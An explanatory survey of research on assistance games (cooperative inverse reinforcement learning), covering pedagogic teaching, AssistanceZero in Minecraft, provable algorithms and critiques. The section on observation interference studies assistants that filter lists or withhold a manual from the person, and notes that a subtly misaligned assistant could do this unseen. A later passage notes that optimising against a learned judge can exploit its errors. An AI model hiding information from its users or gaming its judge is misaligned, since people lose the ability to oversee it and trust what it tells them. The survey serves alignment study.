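*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as a game between a person and a robot who have the same goal but different information. It starts from two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, the robot adopts the person's reward function as its own, so a robot that sees someone wanting coffee would want coffee for itself. It should fetch the coffee for the person, because its aim should always be to serve the person's reward function, whatever that turns out to be. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, as if nobody were learning from it. Making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach it, because the person doesn't explain the steps or show where the spare coffee is.

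The game has these parts:

- States, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for the next state that depend on both players' actions.
- A reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players receive, where $a^H$ is the person's action, $a^R$ is the robot's, and $\theta$ stands for whatever the robot doesn't know about the reward, such as the penalty $w$.
- A starting distribution over states and values of $\theta$, which both players know.
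- A discount factor.

At the start, chance draws $\theta$ and only the person sees it. At every step, both players see the state, act, and observe each other's action. The best pair of policies solves

$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

The person teaches only when a better-informed robot will get more reward for both of them, and the robot asks or watches for the same reason. This objective does not reward teaching or learning in themselves.

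Later papers usually call this an *assistance game*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast it with a model by Fern and colleagues from 2014, in which a machine also helps a person with a hidden goal. The 2014 model treats the person as part of the environment, so it cannot represent the person's reasons for teaching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a single-agent problem, even though each player has to reason about what the other knows. The single-agent problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. An imaginary coordinator sees everything that both players see and gives each of them a rule to follow. The person's rule specifies an action for each possible $\theta$. Only $\theta$ is hidden from the coordinator, so the robot needs to remember only the current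 state and its belief about $\theta$. The solution assumes that the two players agreed on their rules in advance, which real people and robots rarely do.

### Demonstrations as a two-phase game

Learning from demonstrations is an assistance game with two phases. The robot watches the person act in the learning phase, then acts alone in the deployment phase. Because it receives no more evidence during deployment, its best policy maximises the average reward function under its belief, as in Ramachandran and Amir's result.

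If the person acts optimally in the learning phase, the robot's best response is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But acting optimally is not always the person's best response to a robot that learns this way, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove with an example about office supplies.

The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

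Someone who ignores the robot makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above, and makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour responds to two staples with 90 staples, to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each.

Now suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person very slightly prefers staples:

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
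|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 points and gains 4.1 from a better-informed robot. In general, choosing two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, two paperclips to $92\theta$, and one of each to 51, so one of each is best when $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's responses are still optimal when it knows that the person chooses this way, so neither player has a reason to change.

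Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the total in this example by only 0.27 points, from 69 to 69.27, because most people's preferences are clear enough from what they would have made without trying to teach.

A larger test used a robot on a grid with 3 or 10 features. A simulated teacher steered the robot for half the available time, and then the robot started from a random place and acted alone, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. One teacher collected as much reward as possible. The other chose the trajectory that maximised

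$$\theta^\top\Phi(\tau) - \eta\,\lVert \Phi_\theta - \Phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

where $\Phi(\tau)$ holds the trajectory's feature totals, $\Phi_\theta$ holds the average totals that the robot would expect from a teacher with preferences $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much reward the teacher gives up to be clear. In one example with two rewarding areas, the first teacher went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. The second teacher visited both.

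Over 500 random reward functions, robots taught by the second teacher lost less reward and inferred the reward function more accurately. The difference was highly significant for both feature counts. However, the simulated teacher knew exactly which algorithm the robot was running, which a human teacher wouldn't.

The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate reliability β for its teacher. When it assumed a β near zero, it learned nothing from the demonstration. When it assumed a very large β, it expected many different reward functions to produce the same trajectory, so the teacher could not signal which one was right.

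### Teaching while the work is under way

A robot can start helping while it is still learning what a person wants. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) tests a cooking game in which a person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). At each step, the person and the robot can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both score 1 if they end up with the recipe the person wants and 0 otherwise, but the person cannot tell the robot which recipe that is.

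Under standard inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as if alone and often starts with an ingredient that both recipes need, so the robot may pick the wrong recipe. It did so in up to half of the games, depending on the number of recipes. The cooperative solution always produced the right recipe. A person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for one step. Waiting would waste time if the person were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that the person wants a sandwich, because anyone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

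Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot using the standard method can be impossible to correct in time. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. After the first two blocks, shape 1 requires a block at the side next, while for shape 2 the next block can go at the side or on top. Suppose the person wants shape 1 and the robot's initial belief in shape 1 is $b$. If the person places a block at the side, the robot assumes that someone who wanted shape 2 would have done the same half the time. Its belief in shape 1 rises to

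$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.3$ this is 0.46, so the robot still builds shape 2. Placing the block on top would only convince the robot that the person wants shape 2, so the person has no move that leads to shape 1. A robot that expects the person to teach assumes that someone who wanted shape 2 would have made it obvious by placing the block on top, so it interprets a block at the side as a request for shape 1.

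### Reward learning as a special case

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and co-workers, gives a general argument against separating inference from control. Reward learning is an assistance game with an extra rule that the robot can gather evidence about the reward only in the first phase and pursue the reward only in the second. Dropping the rule can't lower the best achievable score, because the players could still behave that way if it were best. It raises the score whenever the robot gains by mixing learning about the reward with pursuing it. This applies to the best policies, which an algorithm with limited computing power may not find.

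The separation rules out at least three useful kinds of behaviour.

A learner can save the teacher effort by waiting to ask a question until it becomes relevant. Suppose the delivery robot might meet any of 20 obstacles, such as flowerbeds, wet cement or sleeping dogs, each on 5% of trips, and each question takes 1 point of the teacher's effort. Asking about all of them before a single trip takes 20 points, while asking only about the obstacles that turn up takes 1 point on average.

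Suppose the parcel must go to either the front door or the garden shed, and the teacher can't answer messages for ten minutes. The two routes share the first six minutes of driving, and each then takes two more. A learner that must know the destination before it sets off waits ten minutes, drives for eight and arrives after 18 minutes. An assistant can keep both options open by driving the shared stretch first. It then waits four minutes at the fork, asks, and arrives after 12 minutes.

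*Learning from ordinary actions.* In an assistance game, the robot can learn about $\theta$ from actions that are neither demonstrations nor answers to questions. If a person moves a plant pot out of the robot's path, the robot can treat this as evidence about $\theta$ and change its plan at once.

Using an inferred reward too early causes a related problem. Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, studies robots that learn from how people have arranged a place, as in the earlier example of the row of shoes. A robot that simply optimises the reward it infers from a room tends to keep the room as it is, because the method assumes that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. Shah instead proposes an assistance game, in which the robot forms an initial belief from the state of the room and revises it as it interacts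 with the person.

In practice, reward learning doesn't always separate inferring preferences from optimising them. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while their learners trained. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) goes further by having a robot ask people to compare two actions while it works. The robot chooses what to ask, and when, based on the expected value of the answers.

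### An assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, usually with about ten possible reward functions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger assistance game in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks while an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Placing or breaking a block scores +1 if it brings the structure closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away.

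The researchers first trained a model of how people build and kept it fixed, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. They then trained the assistant with PPO, the algorithm commonly used in RLHF, but it built almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong because it didn't know the plan, so it learned to avoid building.

Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero must be given the rewards and the result of each move. In the building game both depend on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions in its simulations. With an early model of the person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building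 actions from 200 to 158. The best version of the standard algorithm built 7% and cut the person's actions to 191.

The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first learned to predict what the person would do next and acted only when confident, much like a code-completion tool. The second was the same assistant after fine-tuning on recordings of an expert human assistant. The table shows results with their most realistic model of a person.

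| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Human participants built the same house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order after a practice run. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant broke the others.

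The fine-tuned assistant was a rather weak baseline because, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, they had only nine recorded sessions with a human assistant, whereas AssistanceZero could train in simulation. They did not test RLHF, since people would struggle to judge single moves such as going left instead of up. The results therefore show that a large assistance game can be solved, but not that this approach beats RLHF.

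### Algorithms with guarantees

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it finds a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a proof, for a simpler repeated game. In each of $T$ rounds, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but not in response to the players' actions.

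The researchers measure how far the players fall short of a fraction $c$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$c\,\max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H,\pi_A)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and the second sum is what the players earned. For $c = 1 - 1/e$, about 0.63, this shortfall grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$ under the algorithms, ignoring logarithms, or $\sqrt{T}$ if the players share a code that maps sequences of the person's actions to assistant policies. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. If the best pair would earn 0.8 a round, the players eventually average at least about 0.51 a round.

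The problem is hard because there are so many policy pairs. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$, or about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid searching them all by using diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a list with one response for each of the person's actions, and the person picks whichever entry suits their current preference. Each extra entry helps less as the list grows, and efficient methods exist for maximising functions of this kind. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 0.63 of the best possible value, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

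The guarantee applies only if the person also follows a prescribed algorithm, which changes strategy rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant must also see the reward after each round. In the original game, the robot has to infer the reward from the person's actions. Similarly, an assistant helping someone write a letter may never learn how much they valued the result.

### The cost of planning

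The earliest objection to assistance games was the amount of computation they require. In the 2016 reduction, the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule that gives the person's action for each possible value of $\theta$. It therefore has $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}|\mathcal{A}^R|$ options, where $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the person's and robot's sets of actions and $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of $\theta$. If each has three actions and $\theta$ can be any of six recipes, the coordinator has 2,187 options at every step.

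Malik and colleagues reduced this to the robot's three actions. Because the person knows $\theta$, the planner can work out directly what they would do under any robot plan and ignore every other rule. With three recipes and two ingredients, this cut the time for an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one solved the six-recipe problem in less than half a second. The change also allows for a person who makes Boltzmann errors instead of acting perfectly.

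Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify an even easier class of games, in which one action by the person is enough to reveal the goal. The robot works out what a person would do alone, then how a standard learner would respond, then how a person would teach that learner. It then responds to that teaching, and in this class of games the person's and robot's strategies are jointly optimal. Most tasks fall outside this class, and AssistanceZero, which handles much larger tasks, only approximates the solution.

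### Dependence on a model of the person

An assistance game still needs a model of the teacher. That model has to predict how the teacher responds to the robot as well as how they act alone, so it can be wrong in more ways.

Malik and colleagues compared how often a person and a robot succeeded together when the person did and didn't teach the robot. With four recipes, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time if the person taught, even with random errors. If the person ignored the robot's need to learn, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time when the person made no errors and 40% when the person did. In a very preliminary pilot study, the researchers found some evidence that people do teach robots they work with.

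The block example shows when assuming that people are teaching can make a robot less accurate. Suppose that 30% of people want shape 1 and the robot knows this. The standard robot always builds shape 2 and is right 70% of the time. A robot that expects teaching is right every time if people teach. If they don't, half of those who want shape 2 place their block at the side and get shape 1, so the robot is right only 65% of the time. Compared with the standard robot, it gains 30 percentage points if people teach and loses 5 if they don't.

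Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add that a robot that expects teaching responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control over the result even when its model of them is inaccurate. This helps people who notice how the robot reacts and adjust their own behaviour, but not those who get the wrong shape on their only attempt.

Laidlaw and colleagues built their model of people from 18 recorded sessions with five participants. Models that maximised reward predicted people badly and built far too fast. A behavioural clone of the recorded actions predicted well but finished only 41% of a house in ten minutes, against 80% for real people, probably because its errors accumulated. Combining the clone with planning raised completion to 75%, and assistants trained with the combined model worked best overall. Behavioural cloning therefore helped as a way to model the person rather than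 the assistant.

The game also assumes that the person knows $\theta$, whereas the teachers in Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit were still learning what they liked.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

In the original game, both players see the whole state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player sees only part of it.

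The result is reassuring in one respect, because the best assistant can have reason to keep the person informed. Suppose an assistant can install some software with or without logging, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it gives −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. With a log, the person runs it only when it will work, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. Lang and colleagues showed that training on the approval of a judge who sees only part of what happened can reward the opposite choice.

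But an assistant that shares the person's reward doesn't always reveal everything. Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant *interferes* with the person's observations if it gives them less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have given. They find three reasons for a perfectly aligned assistant to do this.

The assistant's first reason to interfere is to pass on what it knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of available software versions, and only the assistant knows which of them are compatible with the rest of the system. If it can't send a message, its best option is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. If it can tell the person which versions are compatible, it no longer has this reason to interfere. A person who knows how the assistant filters the list also learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there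 is always an optimal pair of policies without interference if one judges interference by what a person who knows the assistant's whole policy can learn, instead of judging each action separately.

Another reason is to find out what the person wants. An assistant might make two similar computers look different to see which kind the person picks, so that it can choose well for them later. This incentive goes away if the person plays optimally or if both sides can communicate freely.

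The third reason is to protect people from their own mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command, and one is better by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so the person expects an average advantage of 4 points. With $\beta = 1$, a person who follows the Boltzmann rule earns an average reward of 3.93 after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual, because people choose wrongly more often when they know that little is at stake. The assistant therefore withholds the manual. Surprisingly, it does this only when $\beta$ is above about 0.77, which means it hides the details from the more reliable people.

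All three kinds of interference benefit the person by definition, since the assistant maximises the person's true reward. But an assistant with slightly wrong goals could also filter a list or withhold a manual, and it would look the same to the person. Better communication removes the first two reasons to interfere but not the third. In simulations where the assistant could hide products from a shopper, it had more reason to interfere when it had more information that the shopper lacked, although hiding a product also destroyed information that only the shopper could have used.

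### Large neural networks

Rohin Shah himself later doubted that assistance games suit systems made by large-scale deep learning. Engineers can build uncertainty about what people want into a system that plans explicitly, but deep learning searches for a network that performs well on the training examples. To be safe in the way the theory describes, that network would itself have to stay uncertain about people's wishes and learn from their behaviour. Many networks could perform equally well in training, and only some would work this way. The theory therefore describes a good assistant but gives no way to ensure that training produces one.

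Chan reached a similar view of the field in a retrospective on the assistive bandit, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. By 2022, the standard approach was RLHF, in which no person acts alongside the machine. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and that the theory was not very fruitful.

AssistanceZero addresses part of this criticism. Its network learned to predict a hidden goal and revise its prediction as the person acted, and the assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training. But they tested it on houses similar to those it had trained on, and Shah's worry is about situations unlike the training examples.

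Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model this way. Each message would be an action, a second language model would play a user with a hidden task, and a third would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Since the judge would know the task, the assistant would earn no reward for fooling the simulated user and would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge and reward the assistant for finding bugs the user had missed. They haven't tried this approach, and the judge would be a learned stand-in for the person's wishes, so optimising against it could magnify its errors, as happens with a reward model.
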